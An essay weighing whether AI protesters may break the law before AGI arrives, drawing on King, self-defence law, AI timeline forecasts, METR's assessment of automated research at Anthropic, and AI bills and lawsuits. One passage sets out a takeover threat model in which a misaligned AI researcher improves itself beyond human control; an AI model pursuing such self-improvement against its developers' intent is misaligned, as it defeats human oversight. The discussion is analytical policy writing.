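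King's objection to waiting differs from the closing-window argument, though an AI protester might quote him when told to give Congress more time. King was writing about an injustice that people were already suffering. He needed no forecast to show that waiting did harm, because segregation harmed people every month and they could describe how. His objection would have held even if lawful means had been certain to end segregation ten years later. The closing-window argument depends on a forecast. If AGI is dangerous in the way Stop AI believes, waiting may do little damage for years before it proves fatal.

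Aloyo gives a similar example to King's from the ethics of war. In this hypothetical case, shortly after the Rwandan genocide began, negotiations had a reasonable chance of ending it but would have taken two weeks. Killers would have murdered many people in that time, so Aloyo thinks armed intervention could have been right if it would have killed fewer innocent people, even though negotiations might well have succeeded. This reasoning depends on the death toll rising with each day of delay, which a forecast of extinction does not imply.

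King's charge of paternalism also doesn't fit people who advise patience about AGI very well. The moderates he criticized did not have to live under segregation, whereas these people would die with everybody else if the protesters were right. The charge fits AI companies better. They set the pace at which everyone is exposed to any danger, and a protester could say that exposing people to a grave risk without their consent already wrongs them. This argument brings her much closer to King, but it also makes the deadline less important. If the wrong is exposure, another year of lobbying means another year of exposure, which is bad but need not be irreversible, and how bad it is still depends on the forecast.

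Breaking the law to prevent a harm may still be justified before the harm has begun. Brownlee argues that people may need to restrain conduct before its combined effects become catastrophic. To identify such conduct, she uses the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's signs that later generations will condemn a current practice: the arguments against it are already well known, its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or lifestyle instead of offering moral reasons, and they avoid facts that would make them face their complicity. Appiah thinks environmental destruction is such a practice. AI development fits less well, because many people who want it to go faster do give moral reasons, such as the diseases it might cure.

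Delay can also hurt by making later action harder. Aloyo imagines states that try sanctions before war. The targeted leader uses the time to build up his army, so a later war would do much more harm. If protesters spend two years lobbying, AI companies could similarly use that time to build data centres and make their products hard to give up. A protester who worries about this needs to know only that AGI gets harder to stop over time, not the year it will arrive. This seems to me the part of King's argument against waiting that an AI protester can most safely use.

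### Striking before the attack

Lawyers have had a similar dispute about self-defence for longer. Ordinarily, a person may use force only if she reasonably believes it is necessary to defend against an imminent unlawful attack. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019), a law article, examines why the attack must be imminent if force is already necessary. Suppose a kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill her on Sunday, and her only chance to overpower him comes on the Tuesday before. If she has to wait until the attack is imminent, she will lose that chance.

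On this view, imminence is a proxy for necessity. It is usually a good one, because a person with days to spare can usually call the police. When an act meets only one of the two requirements, necessity should decide, and the article would drop the imminence requirement. Brownlee points out that some defences closely related to necessity already apply without imminence, as when a doctor has to decide on surgery for a patient who cannot consent.

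*Defending Imminence* argues that the imminence requirement serves a separate purpose. It treats self-defence as a limited right to respond to aggression, and imminence as the point at which a potential threat becomes actual aggression. How badly the defender needs to act early is therefore irrelevant. This would be a problem for AI protesters if they were claiming a right of defence, because a company that trains a model has not attacked anyone, whatever the model may later do.

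States argue over the same point when they claim a right to strike first. The United Nations Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept a right to act before an imminent attack. They often cite a nineteenth-century formula from the *Caroline* case, which requires the necessity of self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming", leaving no choice of means and no time to deliberate. O’Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against ‘imminent’ armed attacks*, observes that these words describe the necessity of responding, not the attack itself. The need to respond could be immediate even if the attack were some way off.

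Some scholars have based a "last window of opportunity" standard on that possibility. Under it, a state may act when waiting longer would leave it unable to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is not close in time. Britain, the United States and Australia have taken positions that reflect this idea. O'Meara concludes that imminence, understood this way, is a proxy for necessity. He also insists that force must be the only reasonable option at the time and that the future attack must be positively identified, so a latent threat does not qualify, however grave.

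The standard seems to suit the closing-window argument, since it depends on whether there will be another chance to prevent the harm rather than on how soon the harm will come. But Michael Schmitt, whose version is best known, also requires that the attack be almost certain and that the aggressor be irrevocably committed to it. Stop AI doesn't claim near-certainty. It defends its deadline by saying that the danger is too great to risk being wrong, and a state that bombed its neighbour on that reasoning would be doing what O'Meara rules out.

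In 1981, Israel destroyed the Osiraq nuclear reactor in Iraq and said that it had to strike before the reactor went "hot". The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The United States said that its view was based solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. O'Meara notes that the reactor was not yet operating and that Israel could have gone to the Security Council.

The standard is also easy to stretch. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025), a blog post on the Israeli and American strikes on Iran that June, compares two of Schmitt's analyses. In 2022, when he rejected Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine, he required that the supposed aggressor have the capability to attack. In 2025, he thought it reasonable to count the likelihood that Iran would acquire that capability in the near term. According to the post, it is unclear whether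 "near term" means a week, a month or a year. By the post's count, at most four states support the standard and 120 oppose it.

Protesters can also shorten the time left for lawful action by choosing an earlier event as the deadline. Stop AI uses the moment when AI can improve its own design, which comes before AGI does its damage. Someone else could choose the training run that makes self-improvement possible, or the construction of the data centre for that run. Each step has some logic, but it brings the deadline closer without any new evidence about the danger.

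The comparison with defensive force has limits, some of which help the protester's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes killing and harming others as "paradigmatic wrongs", to which defence is an exception. Sitting in a doorway is a much smaller wrong, if it is one at all. Schmitt requires near-certainty because a state that misjudges its neighbour kills people who were never going to attack. A mistaken sit-in disrupts some people's morning, so a much lower probability of disaster could justify a sit-in.

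Other differences count against the protester. The captive who overpowers her kidnapper uses force only on the person who threatens her, whereas a blockade also affects receptionists and delivery drivers. A blockade also lacks the direct causal link that the judges in *Schoon* looked for. And a citizen lives under a government that could order an AI company to stop and enforce the order. States have no comparable authority above them, which is part of the reason for letting them defend themselves.

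### Always something else to try

Michael Walzer objected that a state can never know it has reached its last option. He used nearly the same thought for the opposite purpose in *Excusing Terror* (2001), written for The American Prospect weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Some people were excusing terrorism as the last resort of the desperate. Walzer replied, "It is not so easy to reach the last resort." A group would have to try everything, and more than once, because "politics is an art of repetition". He ridiculed the idea that a movement could hold a single demonstration, fail to win at once and then claim that it may move on to murder.

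These two uses are compatible. If nobody can literally run out of options, a rule that demands it is too strict, and a person who claims to have done it is exaggerating. Walzer suggests asking such people exactly what they tried. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, where he worked, he also tells us to picture the group sitting around a table before it chose terror, where some people argued that there were other things to do.

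Walzer was writing about murder, and he thinks that people who really had no alternative to terrorism should do nothing. Hardly anyone would say that about trespass. Repetition also takes time, which Brownlee's bucket-thrower lacks, so relative futility is a fair reply to the demand that protesters keep repeating themselves. But Walzer's point about repetition still weakens claims of futility. If activists normally fail many times before they succeed, an early failure is weak evidence that a lawful campaign is futile, because the campaign may only be new.

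A protester who thinks lobbying is too slow may find that other people share her fears and her forecast but still think it could work in time. Their disagreement is evidence about how fast politics can move, and it comes from people with strong reasons to want it to move fast enough. She needs to explain why they are wrong.

### Whether breaking the law is any faster

Relative futility compares how fast a crisis is developing with how fast politics can respond. In a house fire, anyone can observe both speeds, but with AGI both are forecasts. The protester must also show that breaking the law would be faster, because the slowness of a lawful method is no reason to switch to an unlawful one that is just as slow. The bucket example leaves out this third forecast.

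Suppose that the harm becomes irreversible after a time *H*. Lawful politics alone would bring protection after a time *L*, and lawful politics combined with disobedience would bring it after *D*. The lawful route is relatively futile if *L* is longer than *H*. Disobedience rescues the situation only if

*D* < *H* < *L*.

To take invented numbers, let *L* be five years and *D* three. If the point of no return is eight years away, lawful politics gets there unaided. At four years, disobedience makes the difference. At two years, both are too late. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but as long as disobedience does speed things up, the protection it adds equals the probability that the point of no return falls between *D* and *L*. (This treats protection as all or nothing, which suits extinction better than lesser harms.)

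Shorter timelines strengthen the case for disobedience up to a point, but weaken it once they leave too little time for the disobedience to work.

Brownlee's conditions do not test whether the unlawful act itself would work in time. Her third condition, parsimony, limits how severe an act may be compared with the threat and with what would be needed to avert it, but she says it does not require success. That is reasonable on its own, since people may attempt a rescue that will probably fail. Combined with relative futility, however, it creates a double standard, because the protester can reject lobbying as too slow without having to show that a blockade would work in time. The protester could reply that she is bearing witness and doesn't expect to succeed. That may be a good reason to protest, but then her justification for breaking the law is no longer that Congress is too slow.

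The evidence on speed is mixed. Brownlee reports research suggesting that civil resistance is often far more effective than conventional participation at expanding a society's moral horizons. But she defines civil resistance to include lawful action as well as civil disobedience, so this research doesn't isolate what breaking the law adds. She also quotes Erica Chenoweth's finding that successful mobilisation "often takes years – not weeks or months". That is a serious problem for a group that expects AGI within one to three years, though not for a movement with decades ahead of it.

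The historical examples vary widely in how long legal change took. After Parks's protest in December 1955 and a boycott by 40,000 people, the Supreme Court ruled against segregated buses in 1956. That was fast, but it followed a decade of organising by Parks, and the change came through a court. Henry Morgentaler, a Canadian doctor, argued for liberal abortion laws before a parliamentary committee in 1967 and later performed abortions illegally. Canada's Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in 1988, twenty-one years after he testified.

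Morgentaler's patients did not have to wait that long, however, because each woman got what the law denied her on the day he treated her. Direct disobedience can sometimes supply the remedy itself, without the wait for political change. A blockade outside an AI company does so only if it stops the work.

A blockade meant to make legislators act can work only as fast as the legislature does. If protesters instead use it to stop the work directly, they avoid that delay but have trouble describing what they do as persuasion. Brownlee defines civil disobedience as seeking change "through a deliberative process rather than through coercion". She accepts road blocks and sit-ins, and she allows that activists may impede wrongs as well as question them. But a blockade that lasted long enough to keep a company from building AGI would leave the company and the public very little to deliberate about.

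A protester might accept this and say that she is not engaged in civil disobedience at all. The philosopher Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* that uncivil resistance to injustice can be justified, and even required. *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (Bertram, 2018) explains that one of Delmas's grounds is the Samaritan duty to help people in peril. That duty could cover an attempt to shut a laboratory, but a protester who relied on it could no longer say that she was only asking her fellow citizens to reconsider. She would also have to show that her blockade reduced the danger instead of moving the work to another building or company.

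Protesters may have a middle course, which is to persuade people who can act without waiting for legislation, such as an engineer who could resign after walking past a blockade or a board that could pause a project. Chenoweth finds that movements tend to succeed once they win over insiders with power and resources, and in the climate movement these include corporations and shareholders. This approach fits Brownlee's definition and could be quick. But one company's pause does not bind its competitors, and the permanent worldwide ban that Stop AI wants still needs governments.

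Protesters who do rely on legislators can best reply that disobedience moves an issue up the agenda. When a law is slow to pass, most of the delay may come before anyone takes it up, and disobedience can shorten that wait even if it can't speed up the procedure afterwards. Brownlee argues that activists who step just beyond the law are more likely to be heard, and that politicians are more likely to be asked about them. She sees this as a partial remedy for the advantage that rich people have in being heard. Delmas, quoted by a reader in the comments below Bertram's review, borrows the term "deliberative inertia" for breakdowns of public deliberation in which some issues are blocked from public debate or never come up.

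The reply is persuasive if neglect causes the delay. The poll that Stop AI cites would be consistent with that, because a proposal can have majority support and still never reach a vote. But the poll is also consistent with a legislature that has heard the case and sided with the industry, and more attention would do less to move that legislature. Lawful protest can also attract attention. Reichstadter's hunger strike did so without anyone chaining a door shut, and Chenoweth finds that strikes and boycotts can be especially effective at putting pressure on people in power. A protester who says that only lawbreaking would have been quick enough has to compare her blockade with hunger strikes, strikes and boycotts as well as with another letter to Congress.

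## How soon forecasters expect transformative AI, and how much their dates move

A protester who calls lobbying too slow is relying on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and in November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates closer. The most detailed forecast came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives dates for two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists once a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the authors think this will probably happen during 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar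 work. They put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. This second milestone is the closer match to transformative AI and is, if anything, more demanding.

Experts also think that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

A panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) gave a much later median date for AGI, 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on how to score such predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% expert on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

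The difference in definitions does not explain this gap of more than twenty years. Apart from the limit on cost, the panel's AGI looks easier to achieve than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, yet the panel dates it later. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the survey closed in May 2026, before most of the evidence that led the other forecasters to change their dates. Lee also discusses the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. A protester gains little by quoting this prediction, because nobody will be able to say whether it came true.

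Forecasts of slower AI progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have produced good forecasts. Stop AI's frequent quoting of AI executives is therefore more reasonable than it may seem.

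Still, forecasters have been most wrong about benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue. Most of them correctly expected AI not to have large effects on GDP or employment yet. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. By contrast, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. Someone who doubts that AI will soon do most important cognitive work can fairly point out that forecasts about work have been more accurate than forecasts about benchmarks.

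### What METR found at Anthropic

Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single reason for their shorter dates is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

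METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

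These numbers are less certain than they look. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how well the finding applies to messier work, since many of the tests have clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Sceptics therefore cannot inspect the best evidence for a 2027 date, as they could a record of failed lobbying. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

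Forecasting a date from a measured speed-up requires assuming that the index tracks the skills AI research needs, that the faster pace will continue or increase, and that we know roughly how much progress remains before the milestone.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the part about pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that power. AI researchers, human or automated, improve only the algorithms. So if overall progress has doubled without faster growth in computing power, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled, and Cotra takes a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. In a simple model where labour *L* and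 experimental computing power *C* matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress *A* follows

*A* ∝ √(*L* × *C*).

With *C* fixed, doubling *A* takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

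Better AI could speed up AI research, which would produce still better AI. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of this loop gives superintelligence within a year. In the same simple model, a shortage of computing power for experiments or the growing difficulty of finding ideas could prevent this. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with regret in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

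Lifland and colleagues' forecasts do not depend entirely on compounding. One of their methods extends the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line and gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by July or September 2027. Another extends the speed-ups that employees say they get from AI and gives mid-2028. A third uses Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI does and gives late 2027.

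The agreement among these three methods is less reassuring because they all rely on evidence from one company, and two of them rely on that company's account of itself. The authors' fuller model had also predicted badly. They estimate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, but less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had given this a chance of under 4%. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is basically sound, but if it isn't, the few simulations that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for the source of the error and say they reached no strong conclusions.

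The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation of the speed-up in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain a year later. Nobody credited the 2024 speed-up to AI doing research, because the AI of the time was not good enough.

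If nostalgebraist is right, the case for explosive AI progress in 2027 loses much of its support. The straight-line forecast would still hold as long as the faster pace continued, whatever caused it. METR's reasons for attributing the faster pace to AI are among the redactions, so outsiders cannot compare them with nostalgebraist's explanation.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The other new evidence came from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant, and a lower figure is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss (strictly,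 the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

This does not show that AI is becoming capable seven times as fast. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Models with similar loss can therefore differ in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Forecasters cannot convert a falling loss curve into an arrival date for transformative AI, because a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

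The capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December, researchers at METR offered a hypothesis to explain this, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text while working on a problem, so a better base model need not score proportionately better.

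gw, another pseudonymous writer, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the steep drop may be mostly a backlog of OpenAI research arriving at once, produced by ordinary human effort, and that METR should have treated this as the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has caught up, whereas if AI is driving the improvement, it should stay steep or steepen. Both explanations fit the data so far about equally well, but another year of models should help distinguish them.

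### One forecaster's dates since early 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has published forecasts often enough that readers can track how his dates change. The dates are for different milestones, the easiest of which is the Automated Coder. It is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

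| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's date |
|---|---|---|
| While writing *AI 2027* (published April 2025) | AI better than the best humans at everything | Median: end of 2027 |
| After its publication | AI better than the best humans at everything | Median: end of 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
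| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |

Some of the movement is hard to see because the forecasts use different milestones. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder in late 2029. AI that beats the best humans at everything could also replace software engineers, so his date for that harder milestone must by then have moved at least two years later since he wrote *AI 2027*. It then returned most of the way to where it had been. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records the first large shift to earlier dates, of more than a year within about three months.

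Some of this movement was due to events and some to changes of method. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the progression from full automation of coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of in 2027 as in the scenario. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that their older method had "huge weaknesses". It extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would qualify an AI as an Automated Coder. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers, and their dates got slightly shorter. The METR assessment and the jump to 2027 came three months later.

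When Stop AI chained OpenAI's door in February 2025, Kokotajlo, whose short timelines are among the best known, had a median a little under three years away. When Kaufmyn gave her timeline of one to three years in November 2025, he was about to publish a median four years away for a milestone well short of the one she meant. They may not have disagreed, since someone whose median is four years away can still see a real chance of arrival within three, and Kaufmyn spoke of a risk, not a likelihood. But she could not have cited his median as her deadline, and anyone who had planned a campaign around it would have had to change the plan twice.

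The same history counts against confident long timelines. Kokotajlo's dates got later during 2025, and a critic could reasonably have called the alarm premature at the end of that year, but would have looked complacent eleven months later.

### From a capability to a harm

If the November forecasts are right, by the end of 2027 there will be a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that a company would prefer to its human researchers. For that to lead to extinction, the company would have to use the system to build much more capable AI, the new AI would have to pursue aims that threaten people, and everyone in a position to stop it would have to fail. Lifland and colleagues find much of this plausible. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, that is, to make its goals reliably match what its developers intend, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave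 humanity in an extremely bad position. These judgements about danger could be wrong even if the forecast date is right.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. They also think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. So the evaluators, who had seen confidential evidence of rapid progress, did not infer that the existing models were about to cause a catastrophe. They were not assessing the models of 2027, so their conclusion offers little reassurance about those.

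Stop AI can reply that its point of no return comes at about the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, so the deadline for acting is close to the date that capability arrives, even if the deaths come later. But the milestone does not make anything irreversible by itself. A company could build such a system and decide not to let it work on its successors, or a government could forbid that work. Calling the milestone a point of no return means predicting that nobody will prevent that work in time, perhaps because the next steps would happen too fast. That prediction needs separate support, because a timeline forecast only estimates when the capability will arrive.

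The forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is what the protesters want to bring about. It therefore describes a future in which they and everyone else who wants a slowdown fail. Lifland and colleagues also want a slowdown, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. It is not a deadline, since half the probability is left for later. A 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, for example, leaves 35–65% for 2028 onwards or never. The spread of a forecast matters as much as its midpoint. Two forecasters could each give 40% to arrival before 2028, with one placing nearly all the rest before 2031 and the other spreading it over fifty years. They would agree on the chance of arrival before 2028 but disagree completely about how much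 time there is if it does not happen by then. *AI 2027* can be misread in a similar way because, as Todd notes, the scenario shows its authors' most likely year, which is earlier than their median.

A forecast with a late median can still include a worrying chance that AGI arrives early. Someone who shares the panel's median of 2050 might still see a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2030. That person has long timelines for most purposes, but a one-in-ten chance is high for an event that might kill everyone.

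How worried a person should be about the next few years therefore depends on both how likely AGI is to arrive in that time and how likely it is to cause extinction if it does. To use invented numbers, suppose Anna thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and would then have a 2% chance of causing extinction, while Ben puts those chances at 10% and 30%. Anna's figures imply a 1% risk of extinction from AGI that arrives by 2030. Ben's imply a 3% risk, even though he has longer timelines. A protester who persuades Ben that AGI is coming in 2027 will alarm him a great deal, while Anna may accept the same date and see little reason for civil disobedience.

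## Comparing the arrival of AI with the arrival of a law

If Ben came to expect AGI in 2027, he would still have to ask whether a protective law could come first. Stop AI's argument depends on the answer being no, but the group never defends that answer. Recent AI laws have taken from just under a year to nearly four years to impose their first duties, though legislatures have occasionally passed emergency laws in a day.

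### How long AI laws have taken

The slowest is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but hardly any of its duties applied then. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, were originally also due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

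Two American states moved faster.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Binding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 (enforcement from August 2026) | 4 years 3 months (5 years 3 months) |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Just under a year |
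| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

These times depend on where one starts counting. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them later, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the duties took effect two years and eight months after that release. SB 53 took nearly two years if one counts from the introduction of a stronger bill, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024. But SB 53's author added its main rules for AI developers only in July 2025, less than six months before they took effect.

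The two state laws also passed quickly partly because they demand less. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed largely follows it. Neither lets a state official stop a company from building a more capable model. The EU AI Act goes further, since the Commission can have a dangerous general-purpose model withdrawn from the European market, but a company in San Francisco could keep developing it. Stop AI's premise is about a law that would stop AGI, and no one has yet measured how long such a law takes to pass.

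### Two laws passed in a day

On 6 March 1933, during a banking panic, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States by proclamation. Three days later Congress received a bill that approved the closure and set terms for reopening. Both houses passed it and Roosevelt signed it the same day.

In a more recent case, British ministers feared in April 2025 that the Chinese owner of the Scunthorpe steelworks would let its two blast furnaces run out of raw materials. A blast furnace that goes cold is extremely hard to restart, so the government also had little time to act. Parliament returned from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which became law that day. The Act let ministers tell the company what to do with the plant and take over if it refused.

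An order to stop training large models would resemble both laws in some ways. It would be simple to state, and it would go to a few companies that the government can easily identify. So a legislature can act within one to three years. But in 1933 and 2025, Congress and Parliament had a government that wanted the law, had the votes for it and had already written the text. They also had a deadline that almost nobody disputed, because people could see the queues outside the banks and count the shipments of coal. Even a correct forecast of AGI would not give them a deadline so visible or so widely accepted.

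### The bills in Washington and London

The United States has no federal law that restrains the development of advanced AI, but members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft from the same week that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. By 29 September, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the midterm elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

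Democrats then won control of Congress, and the drafts got stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills at the start of December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the work, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. Such research is close to the step that Stop AI treats as the point of no return.

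Trahan's bill gives some idea of the pace of legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in early June that she had written a draft with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Six months later she has a revised bill that no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

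Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one. Once passed, a bill needs either President Donald Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation in September. He may change his mind, since he has reportedly expressed openness to more guardrails (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). If he doesn't, a federal law before his term ends in January 2029 would need many Republicans to vote against their own president.

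The White House has moved faster than Congress but has compelled companies to do little. On 29 September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for companies to commission outside safety checks. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the accord has no mandatory timeline or penalty. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since set a 31 December deadline for companies to hire their auditors, so that step may take only three months. A president can also drop such an arrangement as quickly as he made it.

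In July 2024, Britain's Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the most powerful AI models. It has not yet introduced a bill. The steel law suggests that this delay is a poor guide to how long a bill would take if ministers made it a priority.

### Asking a court to stop the work

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It is the lawful route for urgent cases, because a judge can grant one before a trial if the damage would otherwise happen first. In California, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, sometimes before hearing from the other side. If the other side hasn't been heard, a hearing on a longer order must follow within 15 days, or 22 for good cause.

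Courts have acted this quickly over a claim of catastrophic danger. In March 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Much as Stop AI does, he reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation. The order lasted six months, until other people published similar material and the government dropped the case.

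Four nonprofits tried something similar against AI companies on 12 November 2026, when the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint, and to stop AI systems from carrying out or directing research into more capable ones without human direction. If a judge granted the order, it would take effect without a new regulator. The order they seek is closer to what Stop AI wants than any bill in Congress.

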